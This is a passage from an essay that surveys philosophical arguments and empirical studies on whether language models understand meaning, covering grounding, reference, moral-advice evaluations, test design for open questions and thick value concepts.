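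A language model with ten trillion parameters has only 10¹³ numbers to work with, so when it replies sensibly to a new conversation, it must be building the reply from parts that it uses in many others. So although Block's machine shows that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, it doesn't show that any real system with such broad abilities lacks it. Block would also call Martians intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us, so he didn't think that intelligence requires a mind built like ours.

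The size argument is much stronger for open-ended conversation than for a fixed test. The CLASH dilemmas, for example, describe only 3,795 characters, and a model trained on them all could easily store the expected answers. The argument is also weaker for short conversations. Block describes a program from the 1960s that picked out key words and answered any mention of a father with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It fooled people for a while, and he suggests that a modest store of conversations combined with such tricks might do as well as most people.

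*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the lack of intelligence in Block's machine, which replays stored answers, shows in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner process. One obvious weakness is that a machine with last year's recordings can't discuss this morning's news. Block answered that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent. But if the paper's general argument is right, longer and more varied tests should eventually expose a system that has only stored answers.

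### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will reveal it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this formally. Let an interpretation f of a concept assign 1 to every valid example or statement x and 0 to every invalid one, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A good exam is a set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

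if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

If language models can interpret things in ways no person would, a model might pass the exam and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages with elaborate fronts and nothing behind them.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were first asked to define each concept, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example that met certain constraints, and 40% of the time when editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When judging whether given examples fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.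 The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because it uses a scale on which guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, produced words that didn't rhyme when asked to use the scheme, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate conversation, judge whether it was one. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. This conclusion fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but failed about half of the editing tasks. It may have had consistent misconceptions or failed at editing for some other reason.

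The main weakness of the study is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it, and support this with examples of errors that they think no such person would make. The rhyme example is convincing. But plenty of people can explain what a Shakespearean sonnet is and couldn't write one, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still miss it in a Reddit post about a family quarrel, which is the kind of text the models had to judge. In another example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. People who know what a cousin is make that mistake too.

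The researchers considered that giving a definition might be too easy a test. When they also required models to judge several examples correctly, the models' later performance improved only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if a model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that gets 95% of such questions right would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

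Even with these objections, a correct definition was poor evidence that these models, all from early 2025 or before, could apply a concept. A model's fluent account of ambivalence is therefore weak evidence that it will notice when somebody is torn. The formal framework is harder to extend to such cases because it assumes that each concept has one correct interpretation, which classifies every example as either an instance of the concept or not, whereas "relief" has borderline cases that no interpretation settles.

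### What a system knows and what it does

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability that someone has, from performance, what they do with it on a given occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf give these examples in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) and argue that researchers often want further proof of competence when a model succeeds, but treat its failure as conclusive evidence that it lacks competence. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat machines as human, but think that researchers shouldn't correct one bias by adopting another.

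Developmental psychologists have long had to deal with misleading failures. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains that babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When psychologists show babies an object that floats without support, the babies stare at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if surprised. They apparently know something about gravity, even though they drop their toys.

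Firestone recommends treating machines with the same care, either by giving people and machines the same limitations or by fitting the task to each. In one case, an image classifier that could answer only from a fixed list of labels gave a pattern of grey bars the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When researchers gave people a similar list, with options such as "bagel" and "starfish", they tended to choose the machine's label too.

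Van Duijn and colleagues mention obstacles specific to language models, including the format of the prompt, limits on the output and the way the input is split into tokens. The splitting might explain some of the bad rhymes, since a model receives pieces of spelling, not sounds.

This approach could let a determined defender excuse any failure. To prevent this, Firestone proposes identifying the obstacle, removing it and testing again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the underlying ability.

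Some of the results on ambiguity resemble the babies' case and others resemble Nim's. The models that misjudged the telescope sentences had the relevant information in their internal activity, so the question or the form of the answer may have been the obstacle. DeepSeek-R1 missed most of the meanings of ambiguous Chinese sentences even after researchers told it that the sentences were ambiguous, so its main difficulty can't have been that it didn't know what to look for.

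### Advice that people prefer

The gap between performance and competence matters most where people already trust the performance. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Evaluators, who numbered 900 according to a Scientific American report on an early version of the study, rated GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The researchers concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

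An earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), found a similar preference. Without being told the source, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's short moral evaluations above those written by people. The human-written evaluations came from university undergraduates, though, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to GPT-4's style.

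Style can't easily explain a win over a professional writer like Appiah, but the ratings still measure only how good the advice seemed. The evaluators had no answer key, so "correct" could mean little more than that they agreed. Maier, a researcher, told PsyPost that the advantage over the ethicist was slight and that convincing advice need not be sound. In Maier's own study of moral dilemmas, models showed a systematic yes–no bias that people didn't share. Such a bias is visible only across many questions, so someone reading a single piece of advice can't notice it.

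A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities describes what better evidence would look like. It defines moral competence as producing morally appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations, and identifies three obstacles to testing for it.

The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Models have read the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so the researchers want unfamiliar questions designed so that models can't answer them by imitation. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, one of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

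Another obstacle is that moral judgments depend on many details at once. A man is usually wrong to lie to his wife, but not if the lie protects her surprise party. Whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The researchers propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details in every question. Suppose a model changes its verdict in 60% of cases when a relevant detail changes. This is good evidence that it recognizes which details matter if irrelevant changes alter only 5% of its verdicts, but no evidence if they also alter 60%. The format should vary too, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

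The remaining obstacle is that moral standards differ between cultures and professions, and better test questions won't change that. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead proposes structural conditions that a model's judgments should meet, without using people's answers as the standard. This avoids choosing whose answers to use, but a model whose judgments are coherent and cruel might still meet the conditions.

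The roadmap proposes tests but reports no results. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote it, believes current systems lack moral competence. He also says the necessary tests don't exist yet, so his view is more a judgment about where the burden of proof lies than a finding.

### Scoring a question with no single answer

An ordinary test needs an answer key, but a question about an ambiguous remark or a contested value may have no single correct answer. Researchers mainly deal with this by comparing a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers, grading the reasons it gives, or checking whether it recognises that the question is open.

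The same replies can look good or bad depending on the method. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The researchers behind *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two models 1,000 times each whether to pull it:

| | Yes | No | No clear verdict | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
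| o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Among GPT-4o's definite answers, 57% were "yes". If people split 57 to 43 on the question, GPT-4o would score almost perfectly for matching the distribution. Yet most users who asked once would get a firm verdict, with no sign that another user had got the opposite one. If the test rewarded recognising the question as open, only replies in the third column could earn credit, and only some of those, because that column includes both serious discussion of the dilemma and vague talk about complexity. A grader who looked only at reasons might give o1-mini full marks if it argued well, even though it said "yes" almost every time.

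Comparing distributions makes most sense when the question is how a group will react, but the choice of measure matters. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two models, the newer being GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Suppose people rate three acts 2, 4 and 6, and a model rates them 1, 4.5 and 8. The correlation is perfect, although none of the model's ratings match people's. Jensen-Shannon divergence, applied to the full range of answers, would detect such differences. But no measure of a group's answers can show whether a model understands one person's mixed feelings, because people may disagree about how someone feels even when that person's feelings aren't mixed.

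When a test grades reasons, two opposite conclusions can earn the same mark, as they can in a school essay. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) criticises moral tests for looking only at the verdict, and argues that any claim about a model's reasoning must be based on the reasoning itself. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide the task into five parts: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a coherent judgment and noticing what information is missing. They also object to scenarios that point out the relevant features in advance, a fair criticism of the character descriptions in CLASH.

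This method needs expert graders, as LALA did, and style can sway them. The facsimile problem is also most serious here, since a model can learn what good reasons sound like. Here too, it helps to change the facts that a reason relies on and check whether the model drops the reason.

A test that rewards a model for recognising open questions comes closest to testing for interpretive closure, but a model can score well on it by calling every question open. The test therefore also needs similar questions that do have an answer, and it should score the two kinds separately, as CLASH does for equal weight and narrow preference. Because almost any question can be called complicated, a good answer should also name the competing readings and what would decide between them.

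Somebody still has to decide which questions have no settled answer. Test writers can make a situation unclear by leaving out a fact. For example, they can write a story in which Alex tells his sister why he offered the narrator a concert ticket, then delete his explanation from one version. Only the full version contains the answer, whatever the graders think of Alex. They can't use this method to control whether the trolley problem has an answer, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether to pull the lever.

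## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Some philosophers argue that a system that has learned only from text can't understand what it writes about relief or a broken promise, however apt its words or high its test scores. In their view, it has only ever dealt with symbols. They have several arguments for this, which rest on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

### The man with the rulebook

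The oldest of these arguments is Searle's Chinese Room, where a man who reads no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking up their shapes in an English rulebook and copying out the shapes it prescribes. People outside take his answers for a native speaker's. The argument has two premises:

1. A computer program works only on the shapes of symbols.
2. Working on the shapes of symbols is never enough for understanding what they mean.

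If both premises are true, no computer understands anything merely by running a program. The man is meant to support the second premise, since he follows every rule without understanding a word.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the machine. Any understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and characters, just as an English speaker's understanding belongs to her and not to one of her brain cells. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. But there might now be two systems in one head. If someone asked the man whether he had been to Beijing, he would answer from his own life in English but from the rulebook in Chinese, and the two answers might differ. When he says that he understands no Chinese, he may be speaking only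 for the system that answers in English.

The dispute is over whether the whole system fails to understand Chinese just because the man in Searle's Chinese room does. That inference looks weak, but rejecting it doesn't show that the system understands anything. No test of behaviour could settle the matter, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect. His argument also applies beyond text, since a program that controls a robot works on symbols too.

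### A dictionary with no way out

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, bears directly on whether meaning can be learned from text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) presents it as the task of learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, with no other language to start from. Every definition leads only to more characters, never to a horse or a cup of tea. Harnad concluded that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own and are meaningful only to people who can already read them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains his point by comparing such symbols to the words in a book.

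Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. He thought a machine could connect some symbols to what its sensors detect and build the rest from those. Language models compute with lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of dictionary symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the models still face the same difficulty, which they call the vector grounding problem.

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller posed the problem in a well-known thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has learned only form, the signals themselves, and that nobody can learn from form alone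 what the signals are about or what the castaways intend by them.

Bender and Koller also predicted that if a castaway asked how to build a catapult for coconuts, the octopus would fail to give a sensible answer because it has never come across the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The comparison favours the models, which were trained on far more text than two castaways could ever send. Still, the prediction was testable, and the evidence has gone against it as a claim about how language models behave. Asking more questions of this kind can't test the remaining claim, that the octopus would mean nothing by its messages even if it never made a mistake.

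### Meaning as a place among other meanings

The dictionary and octopus arguments both depend on the premise that words get their meaning from things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject this premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its conceptual role, which is its relations to other concepts. Van Duijn and colleagues mention "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as concepts that people, like language models, don't get directly from perception.

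"Relief" is a promising case for this view. It differs from joy partly because it requires something bad to have ended or not happened, and text records that connection well. It is less clear whether text can also convey how relief feels.

Some evidence suggests that relations between words mirror relations between things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed language models a few colour words with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, and then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3, the largest model, did well, so it had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another. Another study compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A simple linear formula could convert one kind of model's internal activity into the other's, and larger models matched better.

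However, the same relations can fit different things. Suppose we know only the distances between three words:

d(a, b) = 1, d(b, c) = 1, d(a, c) = 2

The words could be "cold", "warm" and "hot", or the same words in reverse, or "village", "town" and "city". Adding more words would rule out these particular alternatives, but with enough objects, there is always some way to match them to a structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think a network of relations needs some further tie to the world. They make a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

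In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) don't allow even that exception. "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true. A lamp wired to two switches can follow the same pattern, lighting only when both are on, but it doesn't state anything. The authors argue that the pattern can be the meaning of "and" only if A and B are already statements.

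Part of this dispute is open to evidence. Piantadosi and Hill argue that nobody can tell what a model's internal states mean from its design, its training text or the task it was trained on, because conceptual role depends on how those states relate to each other. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, Pavlick similarly thinks researchers should study the representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Researchers have begun to do this for words like "relief" by studying emotion directions in Claude. But even if a model connected relief with burdens, endings and guilt just as people do, philosophers could still disagree about whether those connections amount to meaning.

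### Names and the people who use them

People often refer to things they have never seen and know little about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that Luke first comes across the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a false sentence, such as "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." The proof was actually Kurt Gödel's. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he must be referring to Peano.

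Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke can refer to Peano because of the name's history. A chain of uses leads from Luke back through other speakers to Peano himself, and Luke's own beliefs matter very little. The texts used to train a language model have the same kind of history. On this view, the model receives words that people have already used to refer to things, not just bare forms, and by joining the chain it may refer to those things too.

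This is a good answer to the claim that a model's words can't refer to anything it has never encountered. But Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask only whether a model's words relate to the world, whereas Bender and Koller mainly asked whether a model can learn how words relate to it. Someone can refer to a thing while understanding very little about it, as Luke does with Peano. A model's word "relief" might likewise refer to relief even if the model understands relief no better than Luke understands Peano.

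### Five kinds of grounding

Writers on this subject use "grounding" in different senses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The word "dog" has relational grounding if it is linked to words like "pet" and "furry", sensorimotor grounding if it is linked to the sight of a dog or the movement of stroking one, and epistemic grounding if it is linked to a store of facts about dogs. It has communicative grounding when two speakers make sure they mean the same thing by it. Referential grounding connects the word, or an internal state, to actual dogs.

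They argue that only the last kind connects words to the world, because the others connect one representation to another. This is surprising for sensorimotor grounding, so they offer a thought experiment in which implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link its word for dogs to barking, fur and the throwing of sticks. But it would have learned from recordings of people's experiences, just as a language model learns from people's sentences. Richer recordings therefore wouldn't help if the problem is a model's lack of direct contact with the world.

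Coelho Mollo and Millière think that referential grounding requires two things. First, a state must carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Second, the state must have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information. The function is needed because a representation must be able to be wrong, and smoke doesn't misrepresent anything when it carries information about fire. For example, evolution selected some brain cells for detecting edges in what a person sees, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has failed in its function and misrepresents the scene.

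A language model can meet the first requirement indirectly. Dogs influence what people write about dogs, and that text shapes the model. Most people's connection to enriched uranium is just as indirect, yet they can think and talk about it.

The second requirement is harder to meet. A model trained to predict the next token succeeds when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training on human ratings can supply a standard that concerns the world, if the raters reward truthful answers. If a model trained this way outputs "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin," it has failed at something it was trained to do. They suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt, or training on the moves of a game like Othello, could do the same within a narrow domain.

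Here is roughly what their account implies for three kinds of system:

| Grounding | Text-only assistant | Image–caption model | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Sensorimotor | No | A little | Only with cameras or other sensors |
| Epistemic | Yes | Hardly | Yes, through searches and databases |
| Communicative | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Referential | Yes, if training rewards truth | Not from matching captions | Yes, if training rewards truth or success |

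The entries for communicative grounding are the least certain. A model can ask a user what she means, but often answers ambiguous questions without asking.

The image–caption model in the table, like CLIP, learns only to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing in this training that would give the model the function of describing the world correctly. Having a body isn't enough either. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, but its training doesn't depend on whether the robot succeeds. They contrast this with an agent in a virtual world that learned the names of objects and was rewarded for picking up the right ones. By the same reasoning, a model trained on whether its code runs could acquire a function directed at what computers do. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note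 that models have since become more multimodal and more often work inside systems that use tools, so many current systems belong in more than one column.

The weak point is the step from ratings to truth. Raters reward answers that they believe, so training may have selected for answers that are convincing but false. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have a function and often fail in it, as when an animal flees from a harmless noise. But their account requires the standard to be truth, which is different from convincing raters. The two standards mostly agree on capital cities, because raters can look up the answer, but raters can't check what a woman meant when she said "It's a relief". This route to grounding is therefore weakest for subjective meaning. Researchers could test which standard a model has learned by finding true statements that raters tend to reject and checking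 whether the model's internal activity matches the truth or the raters' judgments.

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that their argument, even if it succeeds, doesn't establish understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves in that case, and whether models might do just as well without it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

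### What did the model mean by "bat"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case against models on ambiguity. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models can't have such intentions.

In one example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" must have meant what she intended, although nobody understood her that way. If a language model produces the same sentence and intends nothing, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means.

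They extend this to words in general. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, so even which English someone is speaking depends partly on their intention. Speakers can't mean whatever they like, because they need some reason to expect others to understand them. But without any intentions behind them, marks could belong to any of countless possible languages.

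The intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in the first concept having led her to speak. Whether the second premise is true therefore depends partly on what happens inside models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment. That is true only of the initial vector, which models then adjust to the context, as Schüle explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024).

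Researchers could test the second premise directly by having a model continue a story about a cave until it wrote that a bat was stuck somewhere. They could use a probe to see whether a pattern for the animal was active just before the word "bat", then suppress that pattern and check whether the sentence changed. If it did, the model would have something close to the structure that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe in Sita.

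They give other reasons for the second premise. One is that the tokens a model processes often don't correspond to meaningful units, but neither do letters, and readers recover words from those. They also argue that a model trained to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about tokens, and that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans with nothing to indicate what its numbers stand for.

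A thought experiment supports this last point. Suppose that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the texts stayed the same, training would produce the same model, so its outputs don't seem to depend on meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this and say that two identical models refer to different things because their words have different histories. But people write partly in response to how things are, so the texts could probably stay the same only if the world were different. If "snow" meant fire in English*, for example, its speakers would have written repeatedly that fire falls from the sky in winter and melts in the hand.

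Intentions also matter to the argument about Luke. Saul Kripke, a founder of the view that names refer through chains of use, held that a speaker must intend to use a name as the person she heard it from did. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any required intention must be very slight, perhaps only an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention would not determine which of the two kinds of bat the word refers to.

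They explain why models' outputs still seem meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by can read it, but only by pretending that somebody wrote it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that it can be useful. If a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning a bat, we take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true, and we may learn something from it. On this view, a chatbot's reply might help the woman who confides in it, but it would make no sense for her to wonder what the chatbot really meant.

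The first premise depends on judgments about cases like Sita's, so experiments on models can't settle it. Even if everyone shared those judgments, they might apply only to people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that a theory of meaning devised for human speakers may not suit machines.

### Is borrowed grounding enough?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. Models use text by human writers, who have already connected words to the world by perceiving things, acting on them and answering to other people for what they say. Floridi and his coauthors think a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France without learning that it is.

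They also define when this borrowing works. Let h be a user's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. A model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader could take from the answer, and P_human(h) is the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. One unsupported claim is enough to break the condition. An Air Canada chatbot broke it by inventing a refund policy for bereaved customers, and would have done so even if it had stated the real policy as well.

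Ambiguity calls for a stricter condition. People in different situations may send the same message, so a safe answer must contain only claims that hold in all of those situations. Suppose two women write, "My father died, and it's a relief." From the first woman's history, a well-informed friend could conclude that she is relieved and grieving. From the second woman's, the friend could conclude that she is relieved and was afraid of him. The two conclusions share only the claim that she is relieved. A reply that assumes grief would be sound for the first woman, but a model can't determine from the message alone which of them wrote it.

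This is a useful standard for answers, but it doesn't test for grounding, since a person's answers could pass or fail it in the same way. The conclusion that models lack grounding comes from how Floridi and colleagues set up their diagram. It has an arrow from people to the world, which stands for experience, but none from models, and it leaves the interpretation of a model's output to the human reader. The mathematics makes these assumptions precise but gives no independent reason to accept them.

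Floridi and colleagues reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if a model's internal states track things in the world, they do so only through text written by people who had contact with those things. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already granted this and compared it to most people's knowledge of uranium. The disagreement is therefore about whether all of a system's grounding can come from other people's contact with the world, since someone who has never been near uranium has still handled other metals, and a text-only model has handled nothing.

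Floridi and colleagues argue that adding cameras, robots or search tools makes no difference, because image files and sensor readings are still representations. But human eyes also turn light into signals, so the objection must be that machines lack experience itself, and that objection isn't specific to text.

Floridi and colleagues make another claim that is easier to test, which is that a model without grounding can't distinguish what is true from what is merely plausible given its training text. Common misconceptions would make a good test because people repeat them so often. If a probe could separate true statements from popular false ones on subjects the probe wasn't trained on, that would count against this claim, although Floridi and colleagues could still say that the model had learned the distinction from careful writers.

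In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models borrow whatever reference they have, and asks how borrowed reference could work inside them. Rhee thinks reference usually involves a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that let people keep track of what they are talking about, rather than the single line from word to thing that philosophers often picture. Since we can't look into other people's minds, we judge what they refer to by whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about the right city.

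Models lack the memories and perceptions in a human profile, but Rhee argues that human practice leaves traces in language, and that training turns these traces into numerical relations that affect a model's output. The evidence includes the emotion directions and patterns for particular things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Rhee calls this evidence indirect and says it doesn't show that models refer to things as people do.

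This account fills a gap in Mandelkern and Linzen's. A chain of uses may connect "Paris" to the city, but the chain doesn't explain how a model gets from the word to the facts that matter in a given conversation. Researchers can also test this account by checking whether context activates the right part of a profile and whether a correction changes it. However, Luke has hardly any profile of Peano and still seems to refer to him. Profiles may therefore be better at explaining how well someone understands a name than what the name refers to, though how well someone understands it may matter more for the question of understanding.

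### Who has to answer for the words?

Ludwig Wittgenstein used the term "language game" for an activity in which words have their use, as when a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. To know what "slab" means is to know how to take part. Some philosophers, including Gubelmann, think that language models now take part in such activities. Gubelmann argues that post-training brings models under the norms that govern language. Floridi and colleagues object that a model doesn't treat a training reward as a reason, which it could accept or reject, and that it bears no responsibility for what it produces.

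Fenoglio (2026) develops this imbalance in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that when a person uses a language model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. Fenoglio follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge. If a friend tells the grieving woman that her father would have forgiven her, she can ask how the friend knows, and can think less of her if she made it up. She can also challenge a chatbot that writes the same sentence and get an apology, but the chatbot has no standing to lose.

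Fenoglio argues that no improvement in a model's behaviour could change this, because taking part in a language game depends on having a certain position among other people. Similarly, saying exactly the right words marries a couple only if the speaker has the authority to marry them, as a registrar does. Fenoglio acknowledges that the criterion rules out behavioural evidence by design, and leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

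The account describes the woman's situation well, but it doesn't show that the chatbot fails to understand her. Fenoglio treats whether it understands her as secondary to where meaning arises. Yet someone can understand a conversation without taking part in it. A stranger who overhears the woman talking to her friend on a bus may understand every word, even though the stranger will never have to answer for anything said. Fenoglio could reply that the stranger learned those words in other conversations, where people did correct her and hold her to what she said. The disagreement would then be about whether someone has to take part in conversations to learn what words mean, or can also learn by listening to them.

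## Can an outsider learn to apply value words?

Value words may be especially hard to learn by listening. When the grieving woman's brother calls her remark cold, he describes how she spoke and also holds it against her. Philosophers call a concept that does both a thick concept. "Cruel" and "brave" are standard examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) also lists "kind", "tactful", "selfish" and "boorish". If we call a guard cruel, we convey roughly that he made somebody suffer, and we condemn him for it. If we call a firefighter brave, we convey that she faced danger, and we express admiration for it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts, which evaluate but describe very little. Someone who hears only that a man did wrong can't tell whether he hit a child or forged a cheque.

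The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that someone cannot always learn what a value word describes without sharing the concern behind it, even if this seems possible for "cruel". If he was right, a system that had only copied past uses of a value word could misapply it to a new case.

### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval, not beliefs about facts. One of them, Allan Gibbard, imagined a tribe called the Kumi who use the word "gopa". As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* (2010), the Kumi first notice that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, then conclude that the act is gopa, and then glory in it. A horrified anthropologist could still learn to use "gopa" correctly,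 because recognising such killings doesn't require glorying in them.

McDowell doubted that all thick concepts work this way. Suppose we define bravery as strength and determination in the face of conflict. Croom imagines someone who wants to read in a hospital full of crying babies and, with great determination, slaps each one to quiet it. He fits the definition, but nobody would call him brave. We could add that the act must not be foolish or out of proportion, but deciding what is foolish takes a value judgment. On McDowell's view, brave acts have something in common, but only people who understand what is admirable about them can see it. Philosophers call such concepts "shapeless" at the descriptive level.

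Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs McDowell's reasoning with four premises, which come to roughly this:

1. People can apply at least some value words correctly or incorrectly, and are not just venting.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any such word must pick out a kind of thing that exists independently of anyone's values.
3. An outsider could in principle learn to recognise any kind of that sort.
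4. There is at least one such value word that an outsider could not learn to apply.

Together, the premises imply that non-cognitivism is false. Experiments on language models bear mainly on the fourth premise, and what they show depends on who counts as an outsider. McDowell meant someone who predicts how a community's members will use a word "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration", not just anyone who rejects their values. Bernard Williams likewise thought that an insightful observer could anticipate a word's use without sharing the values behind it, but only by imaginatively grasping the word's point. An atheist historian might learn in this way to use "blasphemous" just as a medieval monk did.

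The non-cognitivist R. M. Hare thought that even a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness could learn to apply the word "kind" without difficulty. Such a person could notice which qualities people call kind, and predict that people will use the word for someone else with very similar qualities. Blomberg objects that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether someone with no sense of why people value kindness can see the similarity. But he also criticises McDowell's side for not explaining what grasping a word's point in imagination involves, if this is neither sharing the value nor knowing a descriptive rule. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say whether a language model does it.

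### Many rules fit the same examples

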